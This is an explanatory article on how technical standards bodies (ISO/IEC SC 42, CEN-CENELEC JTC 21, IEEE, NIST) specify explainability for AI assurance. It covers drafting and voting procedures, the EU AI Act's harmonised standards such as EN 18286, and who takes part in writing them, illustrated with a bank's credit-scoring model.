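# Technical standards for AI assurance and how they specify explainability

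## What are technical standards and AI assurance, and what does it mean to require an explanation?

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, methods or terms for many organisations to share. Standards cover screw dimensions, ladder testing and digital video formats, and since the late 2010s committees have also been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). AI assurance is the work of measuring how an AI system behaves, evaluating the results, and communicating whether the system deserves the trust that people place in it. This work needs criteria to check a system against, and standards can supply them.

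Lawmakers, regulators and customers often ask that an AI system be explainable, meaning that people can understand why it did what it did. People who write technical standards have found explainability harder to turn into a requirement than most other demands.

A bank uses a machine-learning model, a program that has learned patterns from past loans, to estimate the risk that an applicant will default (fail to repay). The model takes four inputs: income, debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income), missed payments, and years in the current job. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. One applicant scores 0.62, so the bank refuses her, and she asks why.

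### Standards, laws, guidelines and company policies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the world's standards. Their joint drafting rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021), define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. They add that a standard imposes no obligation by itself. The obligation arises when a law or contract refers to the standard.

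Unlike a standard, a law on lending binds a bank whether or not the bank agrees to it. A guideline, such as a regulator's advice on how to write to refused customers, states its issuer's view, and other parties need not have agreed to it. A company policy binds only the bank's own staff, and the bank can change it at any time. A standard is a text that different organisations have agreed on, so two rival banks and an outside assessor can read the same clause and expect the same thing from it. Some standards also have legal weight. In the European Union, harmonised standards are written at the European Commission's request to support EU laws, and a company that follows one can be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

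### Types of document and the force of their verbs

ISO and IEC publish several types of document, which reflect different levels of agreement. An International Standard has passed the full consensus process. A technical specification requires less agreement. ISO and IEC publish one when a full standard may be possible later but support is currently insufficient, consensus is in doubt or the technology is still developing. It may contain requirements, and competing specifications on the same subject are allowed. A technical report provides only information, such as survey data or a description of the state of the art, and the ISO/IEC Directives prohibit it from containing requirements, recommendations or permissions. A publicly available specification responds to an urgent market need. According to ISO's guide to its publications, it lasts at most six years before ISO converts it to another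 type of document or withdraws it.

The main international document on explainability is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025. It describes approaches to explainability and gives guidance on which approach suits which purpose. Its introduction notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, where people discuss methods for explaining an AI system's behaviour under the name of explainability, interpretability, or sometimes transparency. Like most standards, and unlike most laws, the document is not free to read, and the ISO/IEC (2025) catalogue lists it at 204 Swiss francs.

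Standards also differ by content. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists standards for terminology, interfaces, measurement and test methods, management processes, and product performance. It illustrates most of them with a bias audit, a check for unfair outcomes. An auditor needs an agreed meaning of "bias", an agreed way to measure it, some expectation of how the company should organise the work, and a limit on how much bias is acceptable. An audit of the bank's explanations would need the same things, so a standard that only defines "explanation" would not settle how good an explanation has to be.

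Drafters separate the normative text in a standards document from the informative text. Normative text sets the scope and states what users must, should or may do. Informative text helps readers understand the document. All three annexes of TS 6254 are informative, including one on the concerns and limitations of explanations, so an assessor could not fail a bank for ignoring these annexes.

In normative text the verb carries the obligation. The sentences about the bank in this table are invented; the meanings come from the Directives.

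| Verb | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | The bank shall give reasons for a refusal in writing. |
| should | Recommendation | The bank should offer the applicant a telephone call. |
| may | Permission | The bank may send the reasons by email. |
| can | Possibility or capability | A long list of reasons can confuse an applicant. |
| must | Constraint from outside the document | Under national law, lenders must keep records of refusals. |

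A bank can claim that it conforms to the standard if it meets every "shall", even if it ignores every "should". Although "must" is the stronger word in ordinary English, ISO and IEC reserve it for laws of nature and legal duties, so that readers don't mistake these for requirements of the document itself. The engineers' association IEEE gives the verbs the same force in its style manual, which Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* reproduces.

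### The bodies that write AI standards

Seven names come up again and again.

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the subcommittee on artificial intelligence that ISO and IEC run together. TS 6254 came from its working group 3, and the cover of the March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC (2025) names the American National Standards Institute as secretariat.
- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European counterpart. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises, set it up in June 2021, and according to the European Commission it is drafting the harmonised standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.
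- ETSI, the third recognised European organisation, grew out of telecommunications. The AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of AI standards, lists work by its technical committee on securing artificial intelligence.
- IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that publishes standards of its own, among them one on algorithmic bias.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency for measurement science. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is voluntary guidance.
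- National standards bodies represent their countries in ISO and IEC. They also handle the documents at home: BSI's *PD ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) is the British edition of the explainability specification, and BSI (the British Standards Institution) assigns it to its own AI committee, ART/1.
- Accreditation bodies write no AI standards, but they check the organisations that assess others against them. The British one is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

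### How assurance works

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an auditor tells investors whether they can rely on a company's figures. The UK government applies the idea to AI and treats standards as central to it, stating that "without standards we have advice, not assurance." A consultant who uses private criteria to declare a bank's model trustworthy is giving an opinion. If the consultant uses a published standard instead, an outsider can ask which clause was applied and repeat the check.

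Suppose a standard contained this requirement: "The bank shall state the applicant's score and the limit in every refusal letter." The bank collects evidence that it complies, such as copies of letters and a log of scores, and an assessor compares the evidence with the requirement. This comparison is part of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. The assessment can also find that the bank has not met the requirement.

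Assessments are classified by who carries them out. If the bank checks itself, or hires an outside consultant who works under its control, that is a first-party assessment. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a consumer group does, or as the bank would if it checked a model it meant to buy. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. If an independent body is satisfied, it can issue a certificate, which is a written assurance that the product, process or system meets specific requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO does not issue certificates itself, so a company with an "ISO certificate" got it from another organization.

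An accreditation body gives people a reason to trust the certifier by examining its competence and impartiality. However, the UK government notes that a conflict of interest prevents UKAS from accrediting firms that sell "assurance as a service", so a bank that hires one gets a report from an unaccredited firm. A certificate also covers only what the assessor examined. The UK government's example of a certifiable standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. A bank could earn that certificate without making its letter to the refused applicant any clearer.

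Many claims about AI cannot be checked against one clause with one test. For these, assessors use an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes it as a way to combine evidence from development and evidence about the product in one logical structure. The bank's main claim might be that refused applicants can find out why it refused them. Two narrower claims would support it, that the reasons in the letters match what the model did and that ordinary readers understand them, each with its own test results. An assessor can challenge any link, for instance by pointing out that the bank tested the letters only on its own staff.

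Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, consider such cases suitable for AI. For many AI systems, they write, nobody can give a mechanistic explanation (an account of how the parts produce the result) that engineers would accept as proof of safety, so the proof has to come from tests, statistics and structured argument. They concede that assessors still lack a shared template and vocabulary for these arguments, and that building them into standards will take time. They also want the provider to update the case whenever it retrains the model, since the old evidence may no longer hold.

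### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Transparency is one of three terms that people in this field often use interchangeably. It means that appropriate information about a system reaches the people concerned. For example, a bank is transparent if it announces that a model scores applications, lists the model's four inputs, and publishes how often the model errs. An applicant who was refused with a score of 0.62 could read all of this without learning why she received that score.

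ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines explainability as a property of a system that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. Because the definition includes the audience, a system can be explainable to a statistician but not to an applicant.

Interpretability is the least settled of the three. ISO/IEC note that some circles use it to mean what ISO/IEC call explainability. In the narrower sense, a model is interpretable when a person can follow its decision process directly from its structure. If the bank's model were a points table that added points for each missed payment and subtracted points for each year in the job, anyone could work out the score by hand. ISO/IEC remark that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually represent a decision process intelligibly, and publishing every parameter would not change that. For models of that kind, developers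 rely on post hoc explanations, which they make by analysing the model after training.

### Who needs which explanation

ISO/IEC list many people who may want an explanation, from data providers to regulators, and use the example of a loan applicant to show how much their needs differ. A developer can change the system, so an explanation helps the developer most when it refers to the inner workings, for example by showing that the model behaves strangely for applicants with no credit history. The applicant cannot use that explanation because she can change only her own circumstances. She needs reasons that she can understand and act on.

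According to ISO/IEC, people who operate an AI system, such as the loan officer, commonly want to be reassured that its decisions are appropriate and to justify their own actions to others. In one ISO/IEC example, a judge has an automated tool that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The judge may ask whether to use the tool at all, or how reliable its score is in the case at hand, and these questions call for different answers. The loan officer faces the same two questions about the score of 0.62. An auditor wants evidence that the bank's explanations are what the bank claims they are, in a form that allows comparison across many cases.

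These needs can conflict. Several inputs usually influence a score, and ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for the person affected can pick out the ones under that person's control, which puts comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the inner workings. Suppose missed payments did most to push the applicant over the limit, and her debt ratio contributed a little. She cannot undo the missed payments, but she can pay down debt, so a letter about the debt ratio would be useful to her. An auditor who wanted to know what drove the decision would call the same letter misleading. I think the auditor has a point, because a helpful letter could also hide a reason the bank would rather not defend.

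### "The model shall be explainable"

Suppose a standard contained the single clause "The model shall be explainable", and the bank wanted to comply. It could list the four inputs on its website, or write to the applicant that her score exceeded the limit or that missed payments counted against her. It could also give an auditor every parameter of the model, or replace the model with a points table. The bank could defend any of these as compliance, though they differ enormously in cost and in what the applicant learns. The clause does not specify who should understand the explanation, whether it must cover the whole model or one refusal, how closely it has to match the model, or how anyone would check that it does.

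The clause "The model shall be explainable" is poorly drafted by ISO and IEC's own rules. Their Directives define a requirement as conveying objectively verifiable criteria, and they forbid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "Explainable" is just as subjective when no criteria follow it. The Directives also recommend stating requirements in terms of performance rather than design. For example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" prescribes a design, while a performance requirement would say that the table has to withstand stated tests of stability and strength, and leave the choice of legs to the maker. "The model shall be explainable" looks like a performance requirement, but it doesn't state any tests.

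ISO/IEC 17000 allows inspectors to use professional judgement to assess conformity to general requirements. This works only as far as inspectors share a sense of what is good enough, and there is little common practice for explanations of AI models. The Directives are stricter about a product's stability, reliability and lifetime, which drafters may not specify unless a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. Applying the same rule to explainability would keep it out of standards until such a test existed.

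A clause that is easy to check does not solve the problem either. The earlier clause, which requires every refusal letter to state the score and the limit, would satisfy the rule on verifiability because an assessor need only read the letters. But an applicant told that her score was 0.62 and the limit was 0.50 would still not know why the bank had refused her.

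## How is an AI standard drafted, agreed and given legal effect?

A standard could require lenders to name the inputs that raised an applicant's score the most, which would tell a refused applicant more than just her score and the limit. A committee would first have to agree to that clause. At ISO and IEC, experts put forward by the national standards bodies write the texts, and the national bodies vote on them. CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way. Some of their standards also gain legal effect, but only if the European Commission requested them and then accepts them.

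### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives sets out the procedure. Countries that take an active part in a committee are its participating members, and they must vote. A project starts with a proposal that gives the document's scope and the reasons for writing it. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the proposal. At least four of them must also name experts who will do the work, or at least five if the committee has more than 16 participating members, as SC 42 does. This prevents the committee from starting a project that no one intends to work on.

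A working group then drafts the text. Its members join through their national bodies but act as individual experts, not as representatives of their countries. When the draft is mature enough, the committee circulates it, and the national bodies send back comments clause by clause, usually with replacement wording. Most of the argument happens at this stage. The committee moves on once it has consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important interest. Consensus does not require unanimity. If it is unclear whether the committee has reached consensus, the support of two-thirds of the voting participating members can settle the question.

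A future International Standard next goes to all the national bodies for a 12-week enquiry. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. A draft can have two-thirds support and still fail because of the limit on negative votes. For example, if the only voters are 30 participating members, with 22 in favour and 8 against, the draft has 73% support but fails because 8 is more than a quarter of 30.

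A final vote follows the enquiry and uses the same thresholds as the enquiry, but the committee no longer changes the text. The committee can skip this vote if the draft passed its enquiry and needs no technical changes. ISO plans projects on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months.

A technical specification is easier to approve. It needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, with no separate limit on votes against. The 22 to 8 vote that would defeat an International Standard would be enough to approve a technical specification.

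ISO/IEC TS 6254, the specification on explainability, took this path to publication in September 2025. The committee must review a technical specification within three years, so by September 2028 it should decide whether to keep TS 6254, revise it, turn it into an International Standard or withdraw it.

### How IEEE and NIST do it

At IEEE, individuals can vote. A working group writes the draft, and people with an interest in the subject then sign up to vote on it. IEEE limits the share of the voting group that any one interest, such as producers or users, can hold. For the draft to pass, at least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes must be in favour. The working group must consider the comments submitted with the ballots and send any changes to the text back to the voters. IEEE also runs ballots in which organisations vote, but it used individual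 voting for IEEE 7001, its 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. A risk analyst at the bank could vote on such a draft herself, whereas at ISO she would have to persuade her country's committee.

NIST issues its guidance without a vote. For its AI Risk Management Framework, it released two drafts in 2022, took comments from anyone, decided itself what to change, and published the final text in January 2023. This is quicker than a ballot among countries, but it produces agency guidance rather than a consensus standard.

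In 2025 NIST began a pilot that combines its open drafting with the formal process. NIST collects views on a topic, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and passes it to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics were the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. A good zero draft could save a working group many months of writing, but national bodies still need time to comment and vote, and the standards body is free to rewrite the whole text.

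| Document | Who decides | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC International Standard | National bodies | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| ISO/IEC technical specification | Participating members of the committee | Two-thirds of those voting |
| IEEE standard, individual ballot | People who joined the ballot group | A 75% return and 75% approval |
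| NIST guidance | NIST | No vote; public comment on drafts |
| European standard | National members of CEN and CENELEC | A majority of the countries voting, and a larger majority by weighted vote |

### The European route

The standards for the EU's AI Act began with a standardisation request from the Commission. EU law lets the Commission send these requests to the European standards organisations, listing the standards it wants, the legal requirements they should cover and the deadline. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. It replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final text of the law. Standards catalogues list the two versions as M/593 and M/613.

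The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in the request: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency and information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Explainability is not among them, so any requirement about explanations in the European standards has to fit under one of these headings, most naturally transparency or human oversight.

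The joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Each country's standards body has a mirror committee that follows the European work, sends experts to it and decides the country's comments and votes. An expert from the bank would join through that committee. JTC 21 can adopt an international standard in full, and the European Commission prefers this where the text fits the law. But the Commission asked for a new document on quality management because it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, differ from those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

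A finished draft goes out for enquiry, and the national bodies collect comments in their own countries. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces a national copy of one such draft, a Slovenian edition of the quality management draft dated 1 January 2026. JTC 21 normally revises the text in response to the comments and submits it to a formal vote. Larger countries' votes count for more, and to pass, a draft needs the support of enough countries and a large enough share of the weighted vote. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, every member has to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. ISO does not require its members to do either.

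A harmonised standard also carries an annex that maps its clauses to the articles of the law, showing which legal requirement each clause is meant to satisfy. European Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft. The Commission also pays outside experts, known as Harmonised Standards consultants, to compare drafts with the request. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission reviews it again. If the assessment is positive, the Commission adopts a decision to publish a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, according to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. People in the field call this citation. The Official Journal prints the standard's title and number but not its text.

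### Presumption of conformity and its limits

Suppose a software company built the bank's scoring model. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider because it supplies the system, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. The Act classes models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the provider must meet a list of requirements before selling the model.

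Most of these requirements are broad. Without a harmonised standard, the company has to work out what each one demands and be ready to defend its answer. If it follows a cited standard, the authorities have to presume that the model meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the model has to show that it breaks the law. The shift matters a good deal for a credit model because the company assesses the model itself, with no outside check before it goes on sale. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. A cited standard gives the company an agreed text to assess its model against.

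The presumption has limits:

- It reaches only as far as the standard does. The renewed request from the European Commission speaks of requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", and the Commission can cite a standard with restrictions.
- It can fail. If an authority proves that the model breaches the Act, it does not matter that the company followed the standard.
- It concerns the AI Act. A standard cited under that Act gives no presumption under data protection or consumer credit law, and the refused applicant may have rights under both.
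- It isn't compulsory to use it. A provider can ignore the standard and prove conformity by other means, although few small companies would choose to.

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU has long relied on harmonised standards and the CE mark (the maker's sign that a product meets EU rules) for product safety, but had never used them to attest compliance with fundamental rights. A test can show whether a ladder holds 150 kilograms, but whether a credit model treats applicants fairly depends partly on values, and a vote among standards bodies is an odd way to settle those. The usual reply, that the legislature has already made the value choices and the committee only fills in technical detail, is weaker where the law says little and the committee has to decide what is good enough.

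On 5 March 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in access to them can override the reasons for withholding them. Even so, iTeh Standards sells the quality management standard for the AI Act as a PDF.

### EN 18286, the first AI Act standard

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the only one that had completed the whole process by October 2026. According to its official abstract, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it gives requirements and guidance for a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems. It is mainly for providers of high-risk systems and applies to every sector. A quality management system is the set of written procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to control how it designs, tests and maintains its products.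 Article 17 of the AI Act requires one, including procedures for testing before, during and after development, managing data, monitoring the system once customers use it, and reporting serious incidents.

According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, the public enquiry began on 30 October 2025, and the draft was the first of the AI Act standards to reach that stage. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. When they announced its publication at the end of that month, the consumer organisation ANEC wrote in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it expected the citation later in the year.

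According to Digital Policy Alert, the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cited EN 18286, on 14 October 2026, and the harmonised standard took effect that day. The Commission announced it on 19 October, as the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), but the date in the Official Journal is the one with legal effect. A provider that adopted EN 18286 in August was following a published European standard but could not yet claim the benefit of a harmonised one.

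EN 18286 covers one article of the law, so CEN-CENELEC's claim in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is an overstatement. The standard concerns how a company works. It can require a software company to decide who tests the model's explanations, when they do it and where they record the results. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is not the place to set a pass mark for the explanations themselves.

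Banks also have less use for it than the example suggests. If the bank had built the model itself, it would be the provider, but Article 17 lets financial institutions meet most of the duty by following the internal governance rules that already bind them. They must still meet the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. The 2026 amendment to the Act also lets all small and medium-sized companies set up a simpler quality management system, an option previously limited to the very smallest.

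### The other AI Act standards

On 21 October 2026, European Parliament Research described all the other requested standards as still under development. The drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN" until adoption, include prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, prEN 18283 on bias and prEN 18284 on datasets. The two parts of prEN 18229, which matter most for explanations, cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

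Drafts listed as "under development" may or may not be close to a vote. *prEN 18282* (iTeh Standards, 2026) shows a Slovenian edition dated 1 July 2026, so the cybersecurity draft had at least reached the national bodies by then. In early December 2026, the software company can therefore use a cited standard for its quality management system, but it has none for the information it gives the bank about the model.

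Standards are less advanced for general-purpose models, such as the large language models used in chatbots. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. Providers can instead follow a code of practice, but this does not give a presumption of conformity.

### Why the work ran late

The May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. The renewed request of June 2025 moved the deadline to August 2025, and the committee missed that one too.

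The original timetable was optimistic, allowing 23 months for a set of connected standards when ISO allows up to 36 months for a single one. The committee also started work before the law was finished. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, 14 months after the request, and the text changed in the meantime. Drafters have to map each clause of a standard to an article of the Act, so they could not finish until the articles were final.

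JTC 21 could not simply copy international work either, as the trouble with ISO/IEC 42001 shows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes JTC 21 as having drawn the widest participation so far in European AI standardisation, including industry, small companies, academics and civil society groups. Wide participation is meant to make a standard more legitimate, but it also produces more comments to resolve and more chances for sustained opposition. None of these causes involves people failing to do their jobs, which may be why setting a new date did not help.

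### The decision to skip the formal vote

At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed that a draft that passes its enquiry can be published without the formal vote. JTC 21 will then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

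One objection to the small group is that a few people now write text that the whole working group used to negotiate. By the time the others see a draft, its structure is fixed, so anyone who wants a different approach has to argue against a finished document. That is harder for a consumer group with one volunteer than for a large company with several full-time experts.

Deferring the comments is more troubling because it affects what companies will have to follow. An enquiry normally lets drafters fix the problems readers found. Suppose a draft required providers to supply "an appropriate explanation" of each output, and several countries replied that no assessor could check this. Under the accelerated procedure, a draft with enough support could be published with those words still in it. If the Commission then cited it, the software company would get a legal presumption from a clause with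 a known defect. ISO also lets committees skip the last vote, but only when the text needs no technical changes.

CEN-CENELEC reply that the drafting group only consolidates the texts. Each draft still goes to the working groups for information and final comments, and the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. They say they consulted the civil society and small-business organisations that EU law recognises in standard-setting. They also say that the measure is temporary and that JTC 21 will begin the next version immediately after publication.

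This answers the complaint about secrecy fairly well, but it does less to address the complaint about comments. Even if the committee begins a revision immediately, it may not finish it soon, since it has already missed two deadlines. The Commission's review is probably the better safeguard, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard or cite only part of it. But the Commission also wants the standards urgently, so it will review them under the same time pressure. Three weeks into the target quarter, EN 18286 was still the only standard published.

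The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### New dates for high-risk systems

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start.

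Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools and the bank's credit model, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI used as a safety component in products covered by existing EU safety law, such as lifts, has until 2 August 2028.

When the Commission first proposed the postponement, in November 2025, it wanted to tie the start of the duties to the standards. The duties would have begun some months after it confirmed that adequate support was available, or on a set date at the latest. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies a date to plan for, but the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. The legislators wrote only that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place in due time. If there is no cited standard on transparency by then, providers will have to interpret the Act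 on their own, which the postponement was supposed to prevent.

A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the cut-off can stay there without new obligations as long as its design does not change significantly, and so can further units of the same type and model. A bank that starts using a credit model in autumn 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore be refusing applicants years later with a model that never had to meet the new requirements. Retraining would end the exemption only if it counted as a significant change to the design.

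The amendment also gives the standards organisations more work. Some companies have to comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law, and the European Union wants the Commission to request documents that help them satisfy both at once. These documents are supposed to build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which do not yet exist.

### Common specifications and the reform proposal

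Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that it sets itself by a legal act, instead of waiting indefinitely for the standards organisations. They give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission can adopt them if, for example, the organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a text that neglects fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is due within a reasonable time. JTC 21's missed deadlines were the kind of failure that Article 41 provides for. In July 2026 the legislators still counted common specifications among the things that were late.

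The power to adopt common specifications is attractive because it is fast, and the threat of using it may also make a committee work faster. But officials would write the detail without the months of comment and negotiation that make a standard acceptable to the people who use it. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), also raised a copyright problem that must be settled if common specifications are to be both freely accessible and compatible with international standards. It warned that extending their use to more laws before a general reform of standardisation could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

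The Commission proposed that reform on 7 October 2026, in a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standardisation since 2012. Its main aims are faster standard-setting and better representation of smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, attributes the proposal to uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, the spread of common specifications through different laws, and a system that has adapted poorly to fast-moving technology, especially software. The proposal deals with common specifications in the general rules on standardisation. It also covers a Chief Standardisation Officer, a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation, and new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness.

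Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal because it would make it easier for open-source communities to take part in standardisation. Organisations that sell standards may like it less. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text and can change any of it. Meanwhile, JTC 21 is finishing its draft standards for the AI Act under the 2012 rules, and the credit model's provider has less than a year before it has to comply.

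## Who takes part in writing AI standards, and who is left out?

Companies and consultancies supply a large share of the experts who write AI standards. Consumer groups, trade unions and civil rights organisations also take part, but they have fewer people and less money, and the bodies that represent them at European level have no vote. Critics object that private committees are deciding questions about people's rights. One of them, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case in November 2026.

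### How experts get a seat

An analyst at a bank who wants to help write the European AI standards has to join her country's mirror committee, and the national standards body usually charges a membership fee. In JTC 21's working groups she speaks for herself and her employer, while the national delegations make strategic decisions and vote on the drafts.

A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and have several people in the same meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards, quotes an expert who heard delegates from seven countries voice similar opinions and then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants make it even harder to tell whose interests are represented, because a speaker in a JTC 21 meeting gives only a name and a country,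 and a consultant does not have to disclose the client.

Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position its national committee agreed on, so Microsoft cannot decide Ireland's vote on its own. But one JTC 21 expert said a delegate can still sway a meeting through tone or a well-timed question.

Outsiders know less about SC 42, the international committee. It belongs to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. The *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) gives totals of 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts for all of JTC 1, but these figures do not show who employs the experts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 in January 2025, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened some of its working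 groups. The role matters because convenors judge whether a group has reached consensus.

### What it costs to take part

The membership fee is often smaller than the other expenses of taking part. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and the work goes on for years. Natalia Giorgi, who follows the work for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job. An expert from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. Multinationals can pay someone to do all this, and some of their people have known the procedures for twenty years.

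Because of these costs, a membership list is a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people follow its work and at most five write the standards. Newcomers do not always get much help. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness) Annexes survey results* (2024), 8 of the 14 member states that responded had no contact person for small companies, civil society or academics who wanted to take part.

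### Consumer, union and civil society bodies

The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation gives small companies, consumers, environmental interests and workers a right to representation, and the EU funds one organisation for each. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described what these organisations do in JTC 21 and how much they receive in an average year. The grants cover standards of every kind, so only part of the money goes to work on AI.

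- Small Business Standards (SBS) receives €1.65 million. It leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- ANEC, for consumers, receives €1.37 million. It has experts in every JTC 21 working group and set up a task force on AI and consumers in April 2025.
- ECOS, for the environment, receives €833,000. It seems to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions.
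- ETUC, for workers, receives €366,000. It leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness and is active in several working groups.

The four organisations can argue in the working groups but cannot vote on the result. At least one of them still has some influence, since SBS leads the group that developed EN 18286, the only AI Act standard published so far.

The Commission reports that EU money covers most of these organisations' standardisation costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be right, because a grant can repay what a group spent without paying for the second and third experts that a large company would send.

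Other organisations take part without this special status, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms.

At ISO and IEC, the four funded organisations have no automatic right to join. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said working at both the European and international levels would double the resources needed. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) published a paper on how various national bodies try to involve consumer groups, but a group's chances of taking part still depend on its country.

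### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others who appeared in colleagues' posts or in speaker profiles. It found 143 people. It also counted the members of three national AI committees from published information. For ISO, it cited a 2004 study because it found nothing more recent.

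| Group | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, 143 people found online | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French AI committee | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| British AI committee, 89 people | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Dutch AI committee, 52 people | 30 people | Not stated | Not stated |
| ISO standards in general, 2004 | About half, including consultants | Under 10% | 3% |

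In JTC 21, 54 of the 143 participants worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones. But most European firms had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

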